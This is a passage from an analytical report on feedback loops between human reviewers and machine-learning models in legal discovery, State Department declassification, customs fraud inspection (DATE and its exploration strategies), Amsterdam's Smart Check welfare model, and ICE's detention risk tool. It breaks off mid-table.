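Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data in October and concluded that the two reviews were not comparable, because everything aiR selected counted as found, while the older tool's selections counted only if the junior lawyers also marked them relevant. The figures imply that the lawyers marked about 124 of the 1,000 documents relevant, including only 48 of the 73 that the expert considered relevant. Any tool whose selections needed the lawyers' agreement therefore could not find much more than two-thirds of the expert's documents.

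| Who has the last word | aiR recall | Older tool's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool | 88% | 97.2% |

The older tool's 97.2% is less useful than it looks, because its list contained 34,409 documents, three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman also have a stake, since they are defending methods they developed. Their point about the junior lawyers still holds, although it comes from one lawsuit and one team.

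The expert and the lawyers gave the same answer on about 90% of the 1,000 documents, but as with the cables, overall agreement looks high because one answer is rare. They agreed on only 32% of the documents that at least one side marked relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier comparisons in which professional reviewers overlapped by 16% to 35% on this measure. Even when a state archivist judged the same records twice, the two sets of judgments overlapped by only 60% to 81%.

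A model can still be slightly more accurate than the reviewers who trained it. Cormack and Grossman trained an older type of classifier on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. Its decisions overlapped with the expert's by 36%, compared with 32% for the lawyers' own. The gap is small for a test with 73 relevant documents, but they report that it fits earlier results. One likely reason is that tired reviewers make random mistakes, which partly cancel out across thousands of decisions.

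### How caution passes into the model

A classifier can learn a habit that its reviewers share, because other reviewers' decisions do not offset it. If the State Department's reviewers routinely withheld harmless cables about one country in 2020, the model would learn to propose withholding the next year's cables about that country. Reviewers check every proposed exemption, but those with the same habit would approve these proposals, and their approvals could then train the next version. The department also deliberately made the model overprotective so that people would see anything close to an exemption. This guards against leaks, but the public depends on the reviewers to notice when the model is too cautious.

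Labels from outside the review office could help. Lauren Harper of the National Security Archive, a group of historians who request government records, asked whether the department's separate FOIA pilot learned from refusals that requesters had appealed or challenged in court. Stein said that it did not yet, but that doing so was a great idea. An overturned refusal is good evidence that the reviewer was too cautious, but this evidence exists only where someone knew to request the record and cared enough to contest the refusal.

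The problem may soon affect more than cables. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, September 2026) reported concern that using AI on FOIA requests could lead to even more withholding. In 2023, Stein told the committee that the technology could handle names and email accounts but not the more nuanced exemptions.

The success of the cable project also makes later training harder. People decided every cable from 1995 to 1997, but for cables from 1998 on, they have concentrated on those the model classifies with low confidence or proposes to withhold. Retraining therefore faces the selective-labels problem, in which human decisions come mostly from the cables the model sends to reviewers. The random check of 2.5% of confident proposals can help correct for this, because each sampled cable can represent about 40 unread ones.

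### Hours saved and current status

The department's figures for saved effort closely match its figures for the share of cables that reviewers did not read. The projected reduction in manual work from the 1997 pilot was up to 63%, almost exactly the share of cables on which the model was confident. For 1998, Stehle and colleagues report that only 20% of cables needed human review and that reviewers saved over 80% of their time.

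The share of cables removed from human review would equal the share of time saved only if every cable took equally long to review, and the cables left for people are the difficult ones. If a routine cable takes one minute and a difficult one three, removing the routine 80% saves 80 minutes out of every 140, or 57%. Charlston's estimate for the American Historical Association, a cut of over 60% including the data scientists' time, is therefore more plausible than 80%. The Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department* also gives a figure of about 60%, with a development cost of $400,000 and a saving of about half a year's work.

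By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, and staff were adapting it to other kinds of file, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). In 2024 the department used the model on cables from 1999, according to its *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025), which still calls the work a pilot. The department does not appear to have published newer results by early December 2026. It used to brief an advisory committee of historians on its declassification methods, but PolicyRisk's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025) reports that the committee's September and December 2025 meetings were cancelled.

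## Customs officers whose inspections train the selection model

The emails in a lawsuit stay the same while a legal team works, so the team can keep reading from the top of a model's list. A customs service receives new declarations every week, some from importers it has never dealt with, and fraudsters change their methods. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when a customs model learns only from the goods it sends officers to inspect. The study, carried out with the World Customs Organization (WCO), which represents customs administrations, replayed several years of imports to three African countries. In one country, a model that always selected the likeliest frauds did little better than random inspection.

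Importers declare what their goods are, where they come from and what they cost. Each week the model ranks the new declarations and selects a batch for officers to inspect. The officers charge extra duty where they find fraud, and their findings become labels for retraining the model before it ranks the next week's declarations. Most customs offices inspect only about 1% to 5% of imports, so nearly all goods pass without a label, which is a severe form of the selective-labels problem.

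### What DATE predicts

The model in this loop is DATE, short for Dual Attentive Tree-aware Embedding. For each declaration, it predicts the probability of fraud and the extra tax an inspection would bring in. Its main target is undervaluation, which includes declaring goods under a tariff code with a lower duty, such as passing off a television (8% duty) as a computer monitor (no duty). It does not cover goods smugglers never declare.

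DATE starts with 100 small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to a declaration, such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kg. A neural network then learns how much attention to give each tree's result, depending on the importer and the type of goods. The WCO (2020) compared this to running a targeting centre with 100 risk analysts and listening most to those who specialise in the importer or type of goods.

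*DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) describes a used Toyota Venza declared at $16,863. The model gave it a fraud score of 0.98, mainly because the tax due was under 0.18% of the car's value. A used Camry with tax of 12% to 17% scored 0.0001. Officers can see which combinations of features raised a score. The researchers thought this essential because inspectors may resist a model whose scores are unexplained, given that an inspection can mean reading tens of documents, searching hundreds of packages and calming an angry trader.

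DATE, a model that scores imports for fraud and predicts the revenue from inspecting them, was trained on Nigerian imports from 2013 to 2016 and tested on those from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. Of the 1% of imports with the highest fraud scores, 92.7% were fraudulent. The 1% with the highest predicted revenue accounted for 49.3% of all the extra tax that officers had found.

A fault in the data may have inflated these results. For fraudulent imports, the Nigerian system supplied the values officers had entered after inspection instead of the values importers had declared, so the officers' corrections leaked into the model's inputs. The researchers multiplied these values by about 0.6 to imitate the original declarations and retested the model. Precision in the top 1% hardly changed, but the share of revenue in the top 5% fell from 84% to about 77%. The housing office would have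 the same problem if it saved only the caseworker's corrected date.

### The Nigerian pilot

The Nigeria Customs Service and the WCO launched a live pilot on 2 March 2020. The WCO (2020) announced that the pilot would compare Tin Can Island Port, near Lagos, where analysts would use the new algorithms, with Onne Port, where they would use traditional methods.

Kim, Tsai and colleagues had planned three phases. In the first, they would compare the model's predictions with what officers found. In the second, officers would see the predictions before inspecting, to test whether this helped them find more fraud. In the third, the customs service would reduce inspections and weigh the time saved against the tax lost. The second phase would have been especially useful because it would have measured how a prediction affects an officer's search. Neither the WCO nor the researchers appear to have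 published results from any phase by early December 2026.

The pilot prompted the later study. While running DATE live, Kim and colleagues found that concept drift "could be fatal to the model performance". Concept drift is a change over time in the patterns a model has learned, such as when a product starts arriving from a different country. They also warned of confirmation bias, in which a model keeps selecting the kinds of goods it already associates with fraud and so gets new labels only for those.

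### Nine-tenths likely fraud, one-tenth exploration

They responded by dividing the inspections between exploitation, which targets the likeliest frauds, and exploration, which targets items that may teach the model something new. The two compete because each inspection can both catch fraud and produce a label for training. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2018 study of card payments, describes the same overlap, where investigators' checks also supply the training data.

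The hybrid method works as follows for a week with 10,000 declarations, enough officers to inspect 1,000 of them, and a tenth of inspections set aside for exploration:

1. Retrain DATE on every item that officers have inspected so far.
2. Score all 10,000 declarations and select the 900 with the highest fraud scores.
3. Check how much of the available revenue DATE's top choices captured in the most recent four weeks of validation data.
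4. If that share is above a set threshold, select 100 of the remaining 9,100 declarations for their uncertainty, likely revenue and variety. If it isn't, select 100 at random.
5. Have officers inspect all 1,000 items and record whether each was fraudulent and how much extra tax was due.
6. Add the 1,000 results to the training data and repeat the process the next week.

The uncertainty score in step 4 is highest when the model can't tell whether an item is fraudulent:

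uncertainty = 1 − 1.8 × |fraud score − 0.5|

A fraud score of 0.5 gives an uncertainty of 1. A score of 0 or 1 gives 0.1 rather than zero, which leaves the method some chance of selecting items about which the model is wrongly confident. The method then multiplies uncertainty by a revenue weight:

scale = uncertainty × log(predicted extra tax + a small constant)

The logarithm stops a few very valuable shipments from dominating. An item with $2,000 of predicted extra tax gets about two and a half times the weight of one with $20, rather than 100 times.

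The method also estimates how much each item would change the model. DATE represents an item as a list of numbers, z. Since nobody has inspected the item yet, the method assumes that the model's best guess is correct: 1 for fraud if the fraud score is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It then calculates:

arrow = scale × (fraud score − assumed answer) × z

The arrow's length shows how strongly the item would change the model, and its direction shows the kind of change. The items are invented, their lists z are equally long, and the last column uses natural logarithms.

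| Fraud score | Predicted extra tax | Uncertainty | Gap from assumed answer | Relative arrow length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $2,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.80 |
| 0.50 | $20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.30 | $2,000 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 1.46 |
| 0.95 | $2,000 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Doubt affects an arrow's length through both the uncertainty score and the gap, so the first item's arrow is more than 50 times as long as the last one's.

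Choosing the 100 items with the longest arrows could still send officers to 100 nearly identical boxes of shoes. The method therefore uses k-means++, a procedure for choosing well-spread starting points. It selects one item, then favours items whose arrows end far from those of the items already selected. After selecting one box of shoes, it is unlikely to select another like it. It is also unlikely to select items with confident predictions, because their short arrows all end close together.

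The switch to random selection defends against importers who work out the model's patterns and exploit them, because they can't predict a random choice. It also avoids relying on DATE's estimates of its own uncertainty, which are suspect if DATE has been performing badly.

### Replaying three countries' imports

Kim and colleagues call the countries M, N and T. The data cover 0.42 million imports to M, 1.93 million to N and 4.17 million to T, over four or five years each. Fraud rates averaged 1.6%, 4.1% and 8.2% respectively. Officers in all three countries had inspected nearly every import, so the researchers could look up the inspection result for any item a method selected. Each simulation started with one month of labelled data. The inspection rate then fell from 100% by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%, where it stayed.

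The paper's main measure compares a method with perfect selection. In its example, officers inspect 10% of imports and 2% of imports are fraudulent, so even a perfect selector would find fraud in only a fifth of its inspections, a precision of 0.2. A method with a precision of 0.18 gets a normalised score of 0.18 ÷ 0.2, or 0.9. Normalised revenue is likewise the extra tax a method finds divided by the most that any selection of the same size could have found.

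| Normalised revenue | M | N | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely fraud only (DATE) | 0.596 | 0.832 | 0.156 |
| 90% DATE, 10% random | 0.615 | 0.840 | 0.567 |
| 90% DATE, 10% exploration with the switch | 0.608 | 0.837 | 0.575 |
| 90% DATE, 10% exploration without the switch | 0.613 | 0.846 | 0.576 |
| Exploration only, with the switch | 0.282 | 0.521 | 0.258 |
| Exploration only, without the switch | 0.382 | 0.418 | 0.495 |
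| Random only | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.111 |

In country T, using a tenth of inspections for exploration raised normalised revenue from 0.156 to about 0.57. In M and N, the gain was at most about 0.02. Exploration alone did far worse than exploitation alone in M and N, and Kim and colleagues conclude that a customs service needs both. Their claim that pure exploration can't compete doesn't hold in T, where exploration without the switch scored 0.495, more than three times as much as DATE alone.

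The simplest version, which used random exploration, did almost as well as the full method, which scored less than one point higher in T and slightly lower in M and N. The researchers advise customs services to start with something simple. The switch slightly lowered the hybrid's score in every country, but this was not a fair test of its purpose, because importers in old records could not react to a new model.

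The inspections in country T help explain why DATE failed there without exploration. Both systems inspected 410,949 items, with some overlap.

| Items inspected in country T | Number | Fraudulent | Average extra tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid's likely frauds, missed by DATE alone | 216,935 | 36.4% | $1,882 |
| Likely frauds that both systems selected | 152,914 | 21.7% | $782 |
| Selected only by DATE alone | 255,221 | 5.9% | $138 |
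| Hybrid's exploration | 41,100 | 5.8% | $177 |

More than 60% of the inspections selected by DATE alone are in the third row, where the fraud rate was below the national average of 8.2%. Those inspections found no more fraud than exploration did. They also added little to the model's training because the system kept selecting the same 1,392 importers, while the hybrid's exploration alone covered 8,744.

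By these figures, the hybrid found about $535 million in extra tax, compared with $155 million for DATE alone. The explored items brought in only about 1% of that $535 million, and their value came from improving the selection of the other items.

One importer in the simulation had made 59 shipments, eight of them fraudulent, before either system selected any for inspection. DATE alone never caught this importer, but in August 2017 the hybrid selected a $478 shipment for exploration, and the inspection found $71 of unpaid tax. After retraining, the hybrid flagged two of the importer's later fraudulent shipments as likely frauds, and inspecting them recovered $774 and $2,387.

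Trade patterns also changed. In country T, countries A and B were the main sources of one category of clothing in 2015, but country C dominated from 2017. DATE remained stable on its own in country N, whose data match the Nigerian set in size and period. If N is Nigeria, the drift that worried the researchers during the pilot probably began after 2017 or came from a difference between live data and old records.

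### How much to explore

Kim and colleagues tried different shares of exploration and found that 1% worked best in country M and 30% in country T. A customs service can't run that experiment on its own imports, because it would have to inspect nearly all of them.

Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, repeated the exercise with a simpler tree-based model, random exploration and a fourth African country, C. 10% exploration worked best in T and 20% in C, but M and N did best with none. The small gains in M and N in the earlier study may therefore depend on the choice of model. A credit-card study cited in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) similarly found that the model learned most when investigators simply checked the most likely frauds.

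Mai and colleagues then built ADAPT, which adjusts the share of inspections used for exploration over time. It measures how much new declarations differ from those of the past four weeks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the result as a first estimate of the share. For example, a difference of 0.3 gives a first estimate of about 30%. ADAPT then considers shares up to 25 percentage points above or below that estimate, in steps of five, and favours those that have led to good precision before.

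In country T, ADAPT matched the best fixed share of exploration over the whole period, with a normalised revenue of 0.44, but fell behind it in the last six months (0.57 against 0.64). ADAPT recovered 13.2% of the available revenue from new importers, while the model without exploration recovered 1.1%. In country M, where exploration wasn't needed, ADAPT scored 0.56 and pure exploitation scored 0.62. A customs service that doesn't know whether its trade patterns are changing might accept that loss to protect itself in case they are.

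However, the difference score compares declarations, so it could miss a new fraud whose declarations look the same as those for honest trade.

More exploration can delay the detection of a change. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) simulated sudden changes affecting 1% of the data. On two of its test problems, the method detected the change sooner at an exploration rate of 20% than at 80%, whatever the size of the change. Once a few labels suggest a problem, it helps to check more cases from the same part of the data.

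### When officers err, collude or override

The customs simulations assume that officers inspect every item the model recommends and label it correctly. The labels are doubtful even in the original records, since officers who must inspect nearly every import may not search each one thoroughly. Importers probably also cheated less because they knew that officers would open their goods. If a country cuts inspections to 10%, more importers may cheat, but simulations that replay old records can't show this.

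Mistakes do the most damage among the explored items. Suppose officers inspect 1,000 explored items, of which 60 are fraudulent, close to the rate in country T. If they miss 30 of the frauds, the model learns a fraud rate of 3% instead of 6% for importers and goods for which it may have no other data. Thirty mistakes about familiar importers would matter less because the model would also have thousands of correct labels for them.

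Officers may also make more mistakes on these items. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), which had analysts label suspicious emails, points out that people are likely to be unsure about the same cases as the model. Like the cable reviewers, officers may also check less carefully when they know the model predicts they will find nothing. Hiding the reason for each selection would help, but officers would lose the explanations that Kim, Tsai and colleagues thought they needed. One compromise is to reveal the reason only after the officer has recorded a first finding.

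A bribed officer who records a fraudulent import as clean also protects the importer later, because the false label makes future inspections less likely. DATE calculates an importer's risk partly from past fraud findings and marks importers as high-risk if their fraud rates are in the top tenth. A few false labels could keep an importer below that threshold.

Random exploration can help detect officers who miss or hide fraud if the service also assigns the randomly selected items to officers at random. Suppose each officer inspects 300 of these items in a year and 6% are fraudulent. Each officer should find about 18 frauds, and one would almost never find only three by chance. The service would still need to investigate whether that officer was corrupt, careless or badly trained. It can't compare officers this way on items the model selects as likely frauds if officers at different ports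 receive different kinds of goods.

The simulations do not include overrides. If officers skip recommended items that are hard to reach, such as boxes at the back of a full container, the model gets no labels for them. Recording skipped items as clean would be worse, as with the unexamined licence applications, and importers could learn to hide goods in hard-to-reach places.

Officers may also act on a tip or a hunch and inspect goods that the model ranked low. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* recommends combining such searches, which it calls guided learning, with cases that the model selects. This makes an override a kind of exploration that draws on what officers know. The software should record who selected each item and why, because a high fraud rate among shipments inspected on a tip is weak evidence about similar shipments without one.

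### What customs bodies report in 2025 and 2026

Customs bodies now describe this kind of loop as good practice, but they have published little evidence of its results. WCO's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025) says that officers should validate AI recommendations and that their feedback can help retrain models. China Customs funded the report, which does not represent the WCO's official position. It adds that human validation needs a strong integrity policy to limit bias and corruption, and warns that many WCO members lack the technical capacity or infrastructure to benefit fully from AI. Yet AI and machine learning were among the three technologies that interested members most in a 2024 survey, according to WCO's *Smart Customs Project releases a detailed Report on the Adoption of AI/ML* (2025).

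Some customs services use AI to direct officers' attention after scanning rather than to select goods from declarations. Lithuanian Customs' DIRVA system flags possible anomalies in X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons, according to the WTO's *Smarter Screening*. Analysts have up to 30 minutes for a train that may have 60 wagons, or about 30 seconds per wagon. With so little time, they may look mainly at the flagged wagons, and a system that learned from their findings would then get few labels for the rest.

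The United States is turning to AI to find transshipment, in which traders route goods through another country to disguise their origin and avoid tariffs. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) reported in August that a White House trade office had linked more than 40 countries to a raised risk. Law360's *White House Aims Customs AI Tool At Chinese Tariff Evasion* reported that officials were still working on the new tool. Tariff evasion is especially prone to concept drift, because traders have a reason to change routes as soon as enforcement improves. If they move to a country with no record of evasion, a model that learns from inspections will have no examples of the new route unless officers also open some shipments it scored as low-risk.

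## Welfare investigators whose past cases trained a fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department trained its fraud model, Smart Check, on about 3,400 investigations that its staff had already finished, whereas a customs model gets new labels every week as officers open more goods. Smart Check scored new welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The first version wrongly flagged migrants too often, so the city's data scientists adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often instead, and the city abandoned it.

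Most of the detailed figures come from a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists the model and ran their tests on data that it could not share under privacy law. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

### From old investigations to labels

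When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the enforcement department, where investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It also wanted to catch errors early because, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains, people who receive too much must pay it back and may fall into debt.

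Smart Check replaced the caseworker's initial review of an application. It used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city had dropped age after objections from its Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and advocates.

Each past investigation supplied one training example, with facts about the person as inputs and a label recording whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the examples were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

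Labels like these can skew a model even if every one is correct. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 50 applications in each group contain a serious error. Caseworkers open 80 Dutch files and 60 non-Dutch files, and find 40 errors in each set. They needlessly investigated 40 Dutch people and only 20 non-Dutch people. In the training data, however, 50% of the Dutch files and 67% of the non-Dutch files are labelled as worth investigating. A model trained on these files learns to associate errors with traits common among non-Dutch applicants, although both groups make errors equally often.

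Rotterdam's earlier welfare model shows how investigators' suspicions can enter the training data. The municipality's project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), describes a model built from the results of 2015 investigations into people already receiving benefits. The city's earlier methods of choosing people to investigate included profiles of their housing situation. If investigators opened cases because of such a profile, the files would contain many people who fitted it and few who didn't.

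The project team also mined caseworkers' interview notes, so a caseworker's impression of someone could become an input to the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that Rotterdam's algorithm ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) report that when journalists tested the algorithm on invented profiles, financially struggling mothers from outside the Netherlands were among those with the highest risk scores, and being young or speaking little Dutch raised the scores further.

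In the pilot of Rotterdam's model, about 40% of investigations into high-scoring people led the city to end or reclaim a benefit, compared with 30% in a randomly selected control group. But the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

### Four measures of a wrong flag

Amsterdam did run such tests. A false positive was someone the model flagged whose application did not warrant investigation. There are several ways to compare false positives between groups, and Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

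| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch people, but the last suggests bias against Dutch people, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong.

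The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, because staff need to check only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications had nothing wrong with them.

But equalising one measure constrains the others, because:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

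If the model still flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch people, their false positive share could match the Dutch figure of 13.7% only if their false discovery rate fell to about 26%. That would widen the gap in false discovery rates. A city can equalise both measures only if it also flags the groups equally often.

In May 2022, the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined those it flagged. These checks had no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

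The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which Pulitzer Center notes is rarely done before deployment. The caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the reverse of the model's pattern, so the model had not simply copied their bias. The reversal could have happened as in the invented example above. If caseworkers opened more Dutch files on weak grounds, more of those files would have been labelled clean. The journalists' accounts do not test this explanation.

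### Giving the old cases new weights

The city tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. It gave more weight to cases worth investigating that involved people with a Western nationality, and less to those that involved people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for cases that had not been worth investigating.

One common way to set the weights is to divide a label's share of all cases by its share of the group's cases. Suppose the training data contain 600 Western and 400 non-Western cases, and 560 of the 1,000 are investigation-worthy.

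| Group and label | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 300 | 0.56 ÷ 0.50 = 1.12 | 336 |
| Western, not worthy | 300 | 0.44 ÷ 0.50 = 0.88 | 264 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 260 | 0.56 ÷ 0.65 = 0.86 | 224 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 140 | 0.44 ÷ 0.35 = 1.26 | 176 |

Before weighting, 50% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western ones are worthy of investigation. After weighting, both figures are 56%, so the model is less likely to use the other characteristics as stand-ins for nationality.

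In Amsterdam, this removed most of the difference in false positive shares between Western and non-Western nationals. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not examined. The city did not try to correct the bias against men.

Reweighting doesn't correct any labels. If an investigator wrongly decided against a migrant, the model is still trained on that wrong decision. The decision just counts for less, as do correct decisions against other migrants. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, makes the same point about hiring. An employer may suspect that prejudice influenced past decisions without knowing which CVs it affected. By equalising the error rates, the employer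 might choose the right people, but only by luck. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in and around the Dutch public sector, and none used debiasing methods of this kind.

### What the live pilot found

The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model between spring and late summer 2023. This time, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

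According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations and was barely more likely than the old process to find applications that warranted investigation. The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The platform gives no figures, so the journalists' account is easier to check.

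It is also unclear how closely anyone could compare the model with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, which made a direct comparison impossible, but Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed the same applications. According to the city's entry for *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and other staff could still refer unflagged ones. That may explain the discrepancy. If that was the only human review, staff already knew which applications the model had flagged, and automation bias may have made its flags look more accurate than they were, although the city trained staff to avoid it.

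Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low because investigation-worthy cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. This probably explains the excess of investigations. Suppose such cases made up half of the training data but only 7% of new applications, and the two sets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 looks like a 56% chance that an application warrants investigation. But adjusting for the new applicants means multiplying the odds, 0.56 ÷ 0.44 or about 1.27, by 7 ÷ 93. That gives odds of about 0.10, or a chance of only 9%. To flag only applications with a real chance of 56% or more, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

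### Why the correction did not carry over

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed the bias. The city had balanced nationality and labels among people staff had already chosen to investigate, but during the pilot the model scored everyone who applied, including people no caseworker would have suspected. If having several past addresses was common among the migrants in the old files and also among Dutch newcomers to the welfare system, a model balanced on those files could still flag too many of the newcomers.

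The adjustment may also have been too strong. In effect, it assumed that cases worth investigating were equally common in both groups, and the city couldn't tell from the old files whether this was true of all applicants. A random sample of applications, investigated regardless of score, would have given the city better evidence. Rotterdam had such a sample in its control group.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the reversal between men and women, because the city had not reweighted by gender. Changing the weights for nationality could have indirectly affected how the model treated men and women, as it did with parents, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones.

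The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men, a gap of 22%. With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval would range from women being about 20% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to about 80% more likely. The city would need nearly four times as many applications to rule out chance. If the model wrongly flagged several hundred people in the pilot, the gap would be harder to attribute to chance.

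The uncertainty is even greater for smaller groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that a model balanced by nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking every such combination would mean testing many groups of only a handful of people.

### Two readings of the failure

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.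 The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Some critics see the outcome as support for the view that governments should not use such tools at all. In March 2022, the Participation Council had called for an end to the project, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. One pilot, especially one with a badly set threshold, can't show that every such model must be unfair, but the critics' argument about proportionality would apply even to a model that treated every group equally.

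The pilot did work as a test, because the city found that the tool was biased and stopped using it before it could affect more people. But the reweighted model had passed the earlier tests, and the city had told the public in the register entry that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The new bias appeared only when the city used the model on real applicants, some of whom may have faced needless investigations as a result.

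Under Dutch law, Weerts explains, a seemingly neutral rule may disadvantage a protected group only if it serves a legitimate aim, is effective and necessary, and does no more harm than the aim justifies. An ineffective selection algorithm that disadvantages such a group is therefore illegal discrimination. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check did little better than caseworkers in the pilot. If that is right, the city had no good defence for any bias the model introduced. The case for further testing was stronger if the city's more favourable evaluation is right.

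In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with her university's news site, Cursor, Weerts says that such algorithms should be possible in some cases "if you really do it right". She adds that doing so may not be worth it, and that preventing fraud in the first place might be better.

When the pilot stopped, applications went back to caseworkers, whose screening the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

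## Detention officers whose overrides led to changes in a risk tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports people, changed its risk tool by hand, editing the points it gave for each fact about a person, whereas Amsterdam retrained its welfare model on old cases. The ICE tool recommends whether to detain or release someone while their immigration case is pending. Soon after its launch, supervisors were overriding a quarter of its recommendations, and in January 2014 ICE headquarters rewrote the scoring so that supervisors would need to override it less often. Overrides became rarer, but headquarters had fitted the tool to decisions supervisors were already making, and nothing in the documents ICE later released suggests that it checked whether those decisions were right.

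### How the tool reaches a recommendation

Immigration detention is legally a civil measure, not a punishment. The Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to stop people from absconding or harming others, so the case for detaining someone rests on those two risks. ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) in 2012 to judge these risks more consistently, and some supporters hoped it would also reduce detention. From early 2013, it guided decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. Evans and Koulish (*Manipulating Risk*, 2020) reconstructed the RCA's scoring from documents they obtained by suing the government.

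An officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole responsibility for a child. The software then checks whether the immigration charges make detention mandatory, and then calculates two scores. The public safety score comes mainly from criminal records, and older convictions usually count for less. The flight-risk score comes mostly from the officer's interview. In the first version, having no stable address added two points, and having a spouse or child with US citizenship subtracted two.

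The tool converts each score into a low, medium or high risk level. Originally, the combination of these levels led to one of four recommendations: release the person under supervision, detain them but allow release on payment of a bond, detain them without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor.

The officer records whether he or she agrees with the tool's recommendation and gives reasons for any disagreement. A supervisor then makes the final decision and must justify in writing any departure from the recommendation. The supervisor sees the two risk levels and can open the factors behind them, but doesn't have to. If the tool leaves the decision to the supervisor instead of making a recommendation, there is no override to justify. ICE does not show the assessment to the detained person or to the immigration judge who may later review the decision.

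By February 2013, the tool's recommendations and the supervisors' decisions were far apart:

| | Tool's recommendations | Supervisors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
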